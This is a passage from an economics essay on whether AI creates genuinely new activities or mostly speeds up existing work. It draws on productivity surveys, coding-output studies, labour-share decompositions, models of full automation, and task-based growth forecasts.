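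The 27% is also old for this technology, since the best model that staff could use in August 2025 was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with a newer model as they would have with no AI. However, the poll asked only about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so it leaves out new activities.

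### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers a broader set of questions. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, which it defined as what the worker's team or managers would find valuable: how many months the worker would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work, how many copies of the worker without AI the team would have to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value the worker would have delivered without AI.

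The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

METR had predicted that the gain in speed would be larger than the gain in value, because people who have AI choose different work. Its example is an academic who spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Together with the other 36 hours of work, that makes 156 hours without AI, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But without AI the academic would have skipped the website, so if it is a Cadillac task, the week may be hardly more valuable than one without AI.

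The gap can't be turned into an estimate of how much work is new, because it has other causes too. Doing three times as much of the same work may produce less than three times the value. AI can also create a gap in the other direction by making possible some work that is much more valuable than its length suggests. METR was surprised that the gap was so small. Either low-value extras are less common than its researchers thought, or people who feel three times as fast find it hard to believe that their work is not much more valuable.

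METR doubts the size of both answers, partly because developers in its earlier trial overestimated how much AI helped them. Two of the value questions also should have produced the same result, since someone who would need twice as long to match last month's work without AI would presumably have delivered about half of it in the same time, but the medians differed noticeably. METR also examined the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. It was suspicious of two others, thought that a fifth had produced a great deal of work rather than much more valuable work, and could not judge the last two.

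METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may be better calibrated because they know about the earlier mistakes, or they may have overcorrected for them. The sample could also be biased, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views on AI. About 70% of respondents received payments averaging $200.

As another check, METR asked how much money people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR puts little weight on this apparent evidence of a large gain because a language model had estimated the salaries, the answers varied widely, and most of the benefit of an employee's better work goes to the employer.

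### Why controlled trials miss new work

A controlled trial should avoid relying on people's opinions. METR's trials randomly decide, for each task developers submit, whether they may use AI. The first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. The second began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for new participants, but the margin of error on both figures included no effect.

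METR (2026) regards the second result as unreliable. Some developers withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand, and said they had begun to choose different kinds of work that suited the strengths of AI agents. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of the people who would least like to work without AI. Task times also became harder to measure, because developers often work on something else while waiting for an agent.

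Comparing the same task done with and without AI, as a trial does, only makes sense if the developer would do the task either way. If the task is a new activity and the developer leaves it out, the trial misses it. If the developer includes it and it is randomly assigned to be done without AI, someone has to spend 20 hours on a task that may be worth only three hours of work. If the task takes two hours with AI, the trial counts an 18-hour saving, even though nobody would have spent the 20 hours outside the trial.

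In METR's trial, some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR treats this as a flaw in the data, but it is also close to a direct observation of new activity, because the tasks go undone without the tool. A trial designed to measure this could count how many more tasks people abandon without AI. Even that count would overstate new activity, because a developer who expects to have the tool back next month has good reason to wait.

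### More code than software

Counting output avoids having to ask people what they would have done without AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share their code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. To test the method, they also applied it to the adoption of two tools unrelated to AI and found very small effects.

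The main measure was commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The increase shrinks at each step from writing code to giving people a program to use. These steps include pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a shared program, and releases, which are packaged versions for users.

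| What developers produced | Amount with all the AI tools, relative to before | Share of the new amount that is extra |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, and it shows how much the answer depends on the unit. Counting lines suggests that AI users would otherwise have left nearly all of their present work undone, while counting releases suggests less than a quarter. The shares describe an average developer rather than all code, because Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage change, and the least active developers had the largest changes.

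Releases lag behind because people still have to review the code, decide what to publish and launch it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software sources: the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The share of new apps that did not reach even a modest audience went up. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find users, and the data are not enough to tell which. Books seem to have followed a similar pattern. Reimers and Waldfogel, whom Demirer and colleagues cite,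 found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

This is the best evidence that much of the extra output is worth little, but it leaves out the places where new activities are most likely. It does not cover software that firms write for their own use, or apps made for one household, which never appear in a store. To calculate percentage changes, Demirer and colleagues also had to drop developers who had made no commits before adopting AI, and their estimate for releases excludes those who had released nothing in the months before. The 30% therefore leaves out anyone who published a first program thanks to AI.

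*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized business-software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The average rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

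Developers' own use of AI raised the number of pull requests about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase came for everyone at about the same time in early 2026, and He and colleagues can't tell how much of it AI caused. So between a third and a half of the company's current pull requests would not have been made without AI, depending on how much of that later increase it caused. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though the most productive people may have used AI more.

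People may cheat to meet a public target, for instance by splitting one change into several, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features rose by 2.1 times and bug fixes by 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Maintenance, which includes tests, documentation and cleaning up, grew at the overall rate. That is a little surprising, because Anthropic's staff named those jobs as typical of what they would have skipped. The extra work at this company looks more like a larger amount of the usual work. Some of the additional fixes may have cleared old faults nobody had had time for, and others may have repaired new faults in AI-written code.

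The extra output also displaced some existing work. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses many defects. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. This spending would normally be some evidence of value, but the company had set no limit on its developers' use, so nobody had to decide whether each job was worth the money.

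### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tries to estimate by how much in a METR note, though some colleagues dispute its conclusions.

Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning and writing, and need both. If the value of their work is the square root of the product of the two amounts, as for the engineer who wrote documents and code, then producing eight times the code and the same amount of other work makes them √8, or 2.83, times as productive. The estimate hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. It is 2.75 with an elasticity of substitution of ½, and 2.91 with an elasticity of 2. If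 code can't easily replace other work, AI must have sped up coding enormously for researchers to produce eight times as much, and this leaves them more time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers put most of their time into coding.

That calculation assumes every line is as useful as one written before AI, and Kwa gives reasons to doubt this. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for that, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, reduces the gain to around 2. People at METR also produce what Kwa calls "barely useful code", such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, or a complete reworking of a project's statistics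 for one check. Kwa thinks such code could be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code.

The value of this extra work also has a lower limit. If a researcher chooses to spend an hour with AI on a task that would have taken 25 hours by hand, instead of spending that hour on core code, the result should be worth at least an hour of core work. That is a twenty-fifth of the time the task would have taken by hand. The argument fails if people build gadgets for fun, which Kwa accepts they may. Taking all this into account, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, much less than the eightfold increase in code.

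### Jobs that used to cost too much

Firms typically put off rewriting a large program in a different programming language, because it takes years, users see little difference at the end, and the engineers could be adding features instead. Jarred Sumner (2026) describes such a job in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in a language called Zig. Sumner, working alone, supervised Claude in moving it to Rust in 11 days.

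*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, an article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), reports that GitHub similarly rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

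These savings are impressive, but they don't show that nobody would have done the work otherwise. Firms have always rewritten some of their programs at great expense, and either company might have done so later. If the team would have had eight engineers who each cost $250,000 a year, the rewrite would have cost GitHub $2 million to $4 million. If GitHub would have refused to pay that, the rewrite was a new activity, and its value to the company lies between that sum and the much smaller one it spent. The benefit is mostly indirect, such as fewer crashes, because Rust's checks rule out many memory errors.

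*When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. The company could have put four engineers on it for a year but had not, although engineers who can do such work are scarce, and people find it hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. The value of the fixes depends on how often the errors had bothered anyone.

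All these estimates of human effort come from people who ran the projects, and their employers have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. The cases establish that one engineer with a modest budget can now do a job that would have taken a team a year. They can't show how common such jobs are, because people write about the rewrites that went well.

### Workers outside programming

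For other kinds of work, the evidence comes from surveys and usage records. None of them include the question Anthropic put to its own staff, whether anyone would have done the work otherwise. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) and *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) report Ipsos polls of a representative panel of Americans. Bick and colleagues also use a nationally representative survey. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's report on how people use Claude, combines usage records with a survey of about 9,700 users. A separate Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

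| Source | What it measures | Result | Does it ask about work without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2026 | Changes in the tasks of people who use AI at least as much for work as privately | 27% say AI replaced some of their tasks; 21% say they started new ones | Partly: it asks what changed because of AI, but only in the worker's own job |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | Whether AI does most or all of a task that the worker or team used to hand to someone else | 20% of workers say yes for at least one of ten tasks | Partly: it asks who did the task before, so it can find only substitution |
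| Bick and colleagues, 2026 | Which workers use AI, and for which tasks | At least a fifth of workers use it in over 80% of occupations and on over 40% of tasks | No, it records use |
| Anthropic, survey begun in April 2026 | Ways in which Claude users say they gain | 86% report more speed, 82% a wider scope, 27% savings on services | Only the answer on services does |
| Anthropic, October 2025 to April 2026 | Estimated value of Claude Code tasks | Up about 25% in seven months | No, it records use |

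The figure of 21% comes closest to measuring new activities, but it is a share of people, not of work, so somebody who started one small task counts as much as somebody whose whole job changed. The tasks may also be new only to the worker. Epoch AI's example, a data analysis that would normally require the worker to know how to code, could be substitution, like the sales manager's forecast. Among all employed people who use AI, including those who use it mostly in private, Ipsos found that 20% had handed over tasks and 15% had taken on new ones.

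In the July poll, about one in six tasks people did with AI took longer than before. Some of the extra time probably went to correcting the AI's output. Epoch AI suggests that some may have gone to doing more of the task or doing it better, which would be extra work that a measure of hours saved doesn't capture. But the poll's ten tasks came from a government list of existing work, which has no entry for new activities.

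About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users were computing specialists, compared with 4% of the workforce, and only 12% were women. The 82% who reported a wider scope can now do things they could not do before, but other people may already have been doing those things. The 27% who saved on services they would otherwise have bought were replacing work that a professional used to do or would have done. This figure is unrelated to the 27% of work that Anthropic's staff would otherwise have left undone, or to the 27% of workers who told Epoch AI that they had lost tasks to AI.

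The estimated value of Claude Code tasks rose by 25%. This is good evidence that people are giving Claude Code harder jobs, but weak evidence that the jobs are worth more to them, so it does little to contradict the idea that people are using AI for trifles. Anthropic estimated each task's value by comparing it with advertisements for freelance work, which show what somebody was prepared to pay a person for a similar job. Most Claude Code users never placed such an advertisement. If a user would not have hired a freelancer, the freelancer's fee is an upper limit on what the task was worth to them, as $6 was for the extra call reviews.

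### Private use

Much chatbot use is unrelated to work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI and several universities, found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Personal use is less common on Claude. Excluding Claude Code, Anthropic's Economic Index classifies about 35% of conversations as personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Both studies sorted conversations by content, so they show what people use AI for but not whether they would have done it otherwise.

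A lot of private AI use probably replaces unpaid effort or older software. A quarter of personal conversations on Claude produce an explanation and 22% produce a recommendation, while only 6% produce a document. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at six in the evening as on average. Most people who want a recipe or an explanation could have found one in a book, on a website or from a friend. AI may give them a better or quicker result, but they would seldom have gone without one.

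Other private uses are more likely to be new. More than 80% of creative writing with Claude is personal, much of it fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry, and only some of these users would have written their stories without AI. Conversations about starting a business peak at weekends, when people have time to pursue plans they might otherwise have dropped, but the records don't show whether a business opened. Requests for advice about sleep are most common around five in the morning. People could have used a search engine at that hour, but few could have talked the problem over with someone who was awake.

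## Who does the new work, people or machines

A new activity creates jobs directly only if people do part of the work. Asking a chatbot for sleep advice at five in the morning may be a new activity, but nobody earns a wage from the conversation. Economists studying whether new work makes up for the jobs that machines take therefore look at new tasks for workers, and American records let them do this back to the 1940s.

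### Displacement and reinstatement in American data

Economists measure the demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. It equals the value that firms add to the materials they buy, multiplied by labour's share of that value. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, tie labour's share to the tasks that people do. Their model places all the tasks in the economy on a line of length 1, from *N* − 1 to *N*, with the tasks that suit people best at the *N* end. Machines do every task up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share is *N* − *I*.

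Suppose *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, so workers receive 60% of output. If a new machine moves *I* to 0.45, labour's share falls to 55%, which is the displacement effect. The machine also makes production cheaper, so output grows, which pushes up the wage bill (the productivity effect). With a 55% share, the wage bill rises overall only if output grows by more than about 9%. If new labour tasks then move *N* to 1.05, labour's share returns to 60%, which is the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that workers have less to fear from brilliant machines than from "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace people while barely cutting costs.

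Nobody records tasks as they pass from people to machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the changes from industry accounts. For each American industry, they took the change in labour's share, subtracted the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain, and attributed the remainder to changes in tasks. They averaged each industry's remainder over five years and counted negative averages as displacement and positive ones as reinstatement. They measured the productivity effect by the growth of output per person.

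| Effect on the wage bill per person, a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Actual growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

New labour tasks offset almost all the displacement in the first four decades, but only half of it in the next three, a ratio that also appears in scenario models of AI. Manufacturing fared worst, with displacement of about 1.1% a year. Growth in the wage bill slowed by 1.17 percentage points. Slower output growth accounts for about three-quarters of that slowdown, and the change in tasks accounts for a smaller part.

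Because the method estimates changes in tasks as a remainder, it also picks up whatever else changed labour's share. If firms gained the power to charge higher prices or hold down pay, for instance, the method would count the result as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this problem and leave it to later work. They checked their estimates against other data and found that tasks shifted against labour in industries with more robots or more routine jobs, and towards labour in industries with more new job titles. The true effects are probably larger than the table shows, because when an industry both automates some tasks and creates others, the table shows only the difference.

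The method also misclassifies new activities that machines perform. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention such tasks in a footnote, with automated detection as the example, and leave them out. Suppose an industry produces $100 of value and pays $60 of it in wages. It then adds an activity that runs entirely on software and produces another $20, and its staff's work and wages stay the same. Labour's share falls from 60% to 50%. The method gives a productivity effect of about +18% and a displacement effect of about −18%, although no worker has lost a task. A fall in labour's share as AI spreads would therefore not by itself show that machines are taking over people's work.

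### Where new job titles come from

Industry accounts can suggest that new labour tasks appeared but can't identify them, so economists use job titles. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of titles to help its staff classify the jobs that people write on their census forms, and adds new ones as they become common. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) traces these additions over eight decades and estimates that most American workers are now in specialties that the index did not contain in 1940. It finds that the new titles were mainly in middle-paid factory and office jobs until about 1980, and have since been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, badly paid services.

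Autor and colleagues also linked occupations to patents, separating inventions that do a worker's tasks from inventions that make the worker's output more useful. New job titles emerged where inventions complemented an occupation's output or demand for it rose for other reasons, and emerged more slowly where inventions automated its tasks. The same occupations tended to receive both kinds of invention. *New Frontiers* finds that automating inventions have reduced the demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than before, while the boost from complementary ones has not grown. This agrees with the industry accounts, which use quite different evidence.

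The estimate that most people now do work that is new since 1940 is probably too high, because it assumes that workers are spread evenly across the job titles in an occupation. If an occupation has 200 titles and ten are new, the method puts 5% of its workers in new work, even if hardly anyone holds the new jobs yet. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, matched the job descriptions that individuals wrote on government survey forms between 2011 and 2023 to the closest title. They found 18.3% of workers in jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three. The error in the estimate for 1940 is probably smaller in proportion, because people have had more time to move into those jobs.

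Only about a third of the people in new work since 1970 hold jobs clearly linked to technology, such as artificial intelligence specialist, a title that entered the index in 2000. The rest do things like planning conferences, which became common as incomes and tastes changed. So AI could create jobs unrelated to AI if it makes people richer and they spend the money on one another's services.

### Who gets the new jobs

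People under 30, graduates and city dwellers are the most likely to do new work, even compared with others in the same occupation, industry and county. Autor and colleagues also followed individual Americans from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Of those doing new work in 1940, 19% were doing new work in 1950, compared with 7% of everyone else, so some people seem to be good at moving from one kind of new work to the next.

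New work pays better than older work, but the advantage fades. The table compares the pay of people in new jobs between 2011 and 2023 with the pay of similar people in jobs that already existed in 1970. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages.

| When the job title appeared | All new jobs | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 | +9.1 | +3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
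| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | About 0 | −1.3 |

The table compares older and newer jobs at one time instead of tracking the same jobs as they aged, so the jobs of the 1970s may never have paid well. But older jobs pay less in both kinds of job, so it is more likely that their pay fell as they aged. Autor told MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* that "the scarcity value erodes" as more people learn the skill. New work can therefore keep supporting wages only if new specialties keep appearing.

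Governments can influence where new kinds of jobs appear. During the Second World War, the United States paid for large factories in counties that had few before. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in comparable counties, about a twentieth of the national share of 7.2%. The two groups of counties had not differed in 1940, before the factories were built.

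People who lose old work seldom get the new work. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and they expect the same of radiologists if AI surpasses them at diagnosis. Even if displacement and reinstatement balance across the whole economy, particular people can lose a great deal. The accounts also don't show whether AI will preserve that balance, because in every earlier period there were tasks that machines could not do.

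### An economy in which computers can do everything

Pascual Restrepo, who devised the decomposition with Acemoglu, has since worked out what would happen if there were no such tasks. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The model divides work into two kinds.

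- Bottleneck work is work that the economy needs more and more of in order to keep growing, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science.
- Supplementary work is work that can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth or becoming exorbitantly expensive. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with the growing amount needed. People may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work is still done entirely by people, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

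Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 10 units of computing power to do an hour of counselling and one unit to do an hour of bookkeeping, and that an extra unit of computing adds $5 to output. A person who can do either saves the economy $50 an hour by counselling and $5 by bookkeeping. The person becomes a counsellor and earns $50, since nobody will pay more for something a computer does at that price. If *Q* is the economy's computing power, *C* is the computing power that would replicate everybody's work, and *A* is what one unit adds to output, then

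output = *A*(*Q* + *C*), total wages = *A* × *C*, labour's share = *C* / (*Q* + *C*).

With 100 counsellors, *C* is 1,000 and wages total $5,000 an hour. When the economy has 1,000 units of computing power, output is $10,000 an hour and workers get half of it. With 99,000 units, output is $500,000 an hour and workers get 1%, although each still earns $50 an hour.

New labour tasks can't change this result. In the earlier model, they raise labour's share of income because no machine can do them, but under Restrepo's assumptions machines could do any new task. A new occupation therefore can't pay more than the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

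Restrepo argues that workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced what they always did, they would earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy they can't be earning less outside it. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because a farm in the zone would have to outbid a data centre for both. The result also applies only to workers as a group, so someone whose scarce skill computers suddenly learn could still take a large pay cut.

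Whether the model describes the real future depends largely on its first assumption, which many people will find too strong for work such as therapy. Restrepo responds by treating the human touch as something that takes a great deal of computing to match, and asks whether a patient would refuse an AI that outperformed the world's best therapists and was available at any hour. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for concerts or football matches, where audiences pay to see people perform. If people spent a steady share of their income on such events as they grew richer, labour's share of income would not fall to zero.

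### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

A common reply to fears about AI is comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo applied to trade. A country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still gain from trade by making the things where its disadvantage is smallest. By the same logic, people should always have something worth doing, even if AI is better at everything.

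Restrepo's model includes comparative advantage. In its example, people specialise in counselling because computers are relatively bad at it. But comparative advantage only decides which job people take, and doesn't keep computers out of that job. As computing power grows, demand for counselling exceeds what 100 people can provide, so computers counsel too and their cost sets the wage. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory never required both countries to specialise. A very large country makes both goods, and its costs determine their prices.

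In this argument, people are protected because computing power used for one job is not available for another. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) asks how long this protection will last, and compares the amount of computing power with the number of worthwhile problems it could be used for.

| | What is scarce | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|
| More problems than computing power can handle | Computing power | They earn wages because they save it |
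| More computing power than problems, and AI can work alone | Problems | Those who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| More computing power than problems, but every job needs a person | People | Everyone works, and wages become more equal |

The number of problems isn't fixed, because firms can find new things for AI to do. Garicano supposes that each solved problem is worth 1 and that AI working alone solves a fraction *z* of them. Turning a vague need into a job that AI can attempt costs *C* (unrelated to Restrepo's *C*), which covers writing instructions, supplying data and checking the result. If *C* is less than *z*, firms keep creating jobs for AI until computing power is scarce, and its price settles at *z* − *C*. For example, if AI solves 80% of problems worth a dollar each, and preparing one costs 30 cents, the price of computing power is 50 cents a problem. If preparation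 costs 90 cents, firms stop creating problems, spare computing power becomes worthless, and AI takes the jobs that already exist.

So new activities can support wages even when no one takes part in them, because they use computing power that might otherwise compete with workers. This helps only if the new activities are worth more than they cost to set up, and a Cadillac task may not be. The model also implies only that wages stay above zero, so they could be very low, particularly if each job needs less and less computing.

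The three conditions for mass redundancy are that AI can work without people, there is more computing power than worthwhile work, and new work takes a lot of effort to define. The first is only partly true so far, since OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of their longer successful tasks. Projections of hundreds of millions of agents by 2027 suggest that the second could come true quickly unless firms find a great deal of new work for them.

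### The evidence on jobs so far

Some of the best data come from Denmark, where the statistical office can link surveys to tax records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 people in late 2024, in eleven occupations that chatbots can help with, including teaching, accounting and software development. Chatbots had created new job tasks for 8.4% of them, including some who did not use chatbots themselves. In 59% of cases, the new task involved introducing or supervising AI, such as checking its output, rather than using it to produce something.

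In the revised study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), about 8% of chatbot users had new tasks where the employer did nothing to promote the technology, compared with 17% or 18% where it did. A common new task among teachers was detecting homework that students had written with AI, and one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI. Economists would count these as new labour tasks, and they take up paid hours. But catching AI-written homework mostly repairs damage that AI has done, so the school is no better off than before chatbots existed.

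Humlum and Vestergaard compared the earnings and hours of chatbot users with those of similar non-users. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no difference and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% either way. Their comparison would miss a change that affected users and non-users equally, for example if an entire occupation lost customers. The study is good evidence about chatbots, but its data end in December 2024, before agents could do long jobs on their own, so it is weak evidence about the AI of 2026.

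American data extend further and look worse, especially for the young. Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have been falling behind since late 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), and the gap was still widening in mid-2026. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or account for higher interest rates and remote work, but they say they can't yet tell whether AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young Danes, but it was no larger in workplaces that had adopted chatbots. This is evidence against firms replacing their own trainees with chatbots, though their customers may be using AI instead of buying from them.

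Evidence on pay is mixed. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT appeared. A later study, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), found that wage growth after 2022 slowed most in exposed occupations. It also found that the pay advantage of American graduates fell from 0.626 to 0.575 between 2022 and 2026. On the logarithmic scale economists normally use, graduates went from earning about 87% more than workers without degrees to about 78% more. The studies cover different periods, and average earnings can mislead in both, because if firms stop hiring beginners, the average pay of the remaining staff goes up even if nobody gets a rise.

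Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, argues that AI is changing work without eliminating whole occupations. Its main example is radiology. Ten years earlier, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Hinton was largely right about the machines, and American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging. But radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check them against the patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report, and an ageing population needs more scans.

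Radiology shows that a job can survive the automation of its best-known task, as the bank teller's did for forty years. But we can't infer from one occupation how often that happens, and people cite radiology because the prediction that AI would replace radiologists failed. The opposite happened to American telephone operators. Autor and colleagues note that when AT&T installed mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators in each city fell by 50% to 80% within ten years. Connecting calls was nearly all of an operator's job, and a call, unlike a radiology report, didn't need anyone's signature.

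## Building new activities into a forecast

Studies of single occupations can't show what AI will do to a whole economy. For that, forecasters need a rule for adding up changes in thousands of tasks, and most of them use one that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem holds that when a task becomes a little cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the saving times the task's share of the economy. If bookkeeping accounts for 1% of GDP and AI makes it a fifth cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. The forecaster lists the tasks, estimates the saving on each, and adds up:

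gain in TFP ≈ Σ (share of GDP × saving).

The formula can leave out what the spare bookkeepers do next because firms in a competitive economy have already moved people and machines between tasks until one more move would gain them nothing. After a small saving, further moves add next to nothing, so the saving itself is almost the whole gain. This holds only for small changes, and the changes from AI may be large.

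### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

The best-known forecast of this kind is Acemoglu's, which covers ten years and multiplies four numbers.

1. Tasks that AI could affect: 20%. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how much of each of 19,265 tasks AI could do. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if the answer was more than half, and weighted occupations by their total wages.
2. Share of those tasks in which AI would pay for itself within ten years: 23%. This comes from a study of computer vision, which Acemoglu extended to all AI for want of anything better. Multiplying the first two numbers gives 4.6% of the economy.
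3. Saving in labour costs on each task: 27%. This is the average of two experiments, one in which ChatGPT made office writing 40% faster and one in which an AI assistant made customer-service staff 14% faster.
4. Share of labour in the cost of these tasks: 53.5%. Multiplying by the 27% gives an overall saving of 14.4%.

The TFP gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over the decade. The 2024 working paper put it at 0.71%. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. If about a quarter of the exposed tasks are harder, and AI saves only 7% of labour costs on them, the gain falls to 0.53%. Acemoglu's estimates for GDP growth are somewhat higher, from 0.93% to 1.56%, because firms also invest in new equipment.

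Tripling one input triples the forecast, and several inputs have changed since 2024. Acemoglu noted that fewer than 1.5% of American firms had invested in AI in 2019. By late 2025, 18% of firms were using it, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. Acemoglu also tested what would happen if computer vision became 10% cheaper each year, a rate he called "quite aggressive". The lowest price for reaching a fixed test score has since fallen by about 92% a year. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because putting AI to work in a firm also takes programming and data, which have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

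The saving on each task has changed least. Korinek and colleagues put it at between 26% and 36% in mid-2026, close to Acemoglu's 27%. They estimate that AI affected 14% of work by then, and that people doing that work used it about one time in ten. With labour at 60% of income and a saving in the middle of that range, these estimates imply that AI had already raised TFP by about 0.3%, nearly half of what Acemoglu expected over the decade. The one-in-ten figure is a judgement based on surveys of firms, so the true gain could easily be half or twice as large.

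### Why new activities count for nothing

A new activity adds nothing to the sum because nobody spent anything on it before AI, so its saving is multiplied by a GDP share of zero. In the call centre example, the formula counts the $11,600 a month that the manager saves on the 2,000 reviews people already did. It leaves out the gain on the other 58,000, whether that is $2,900 or $168,200.

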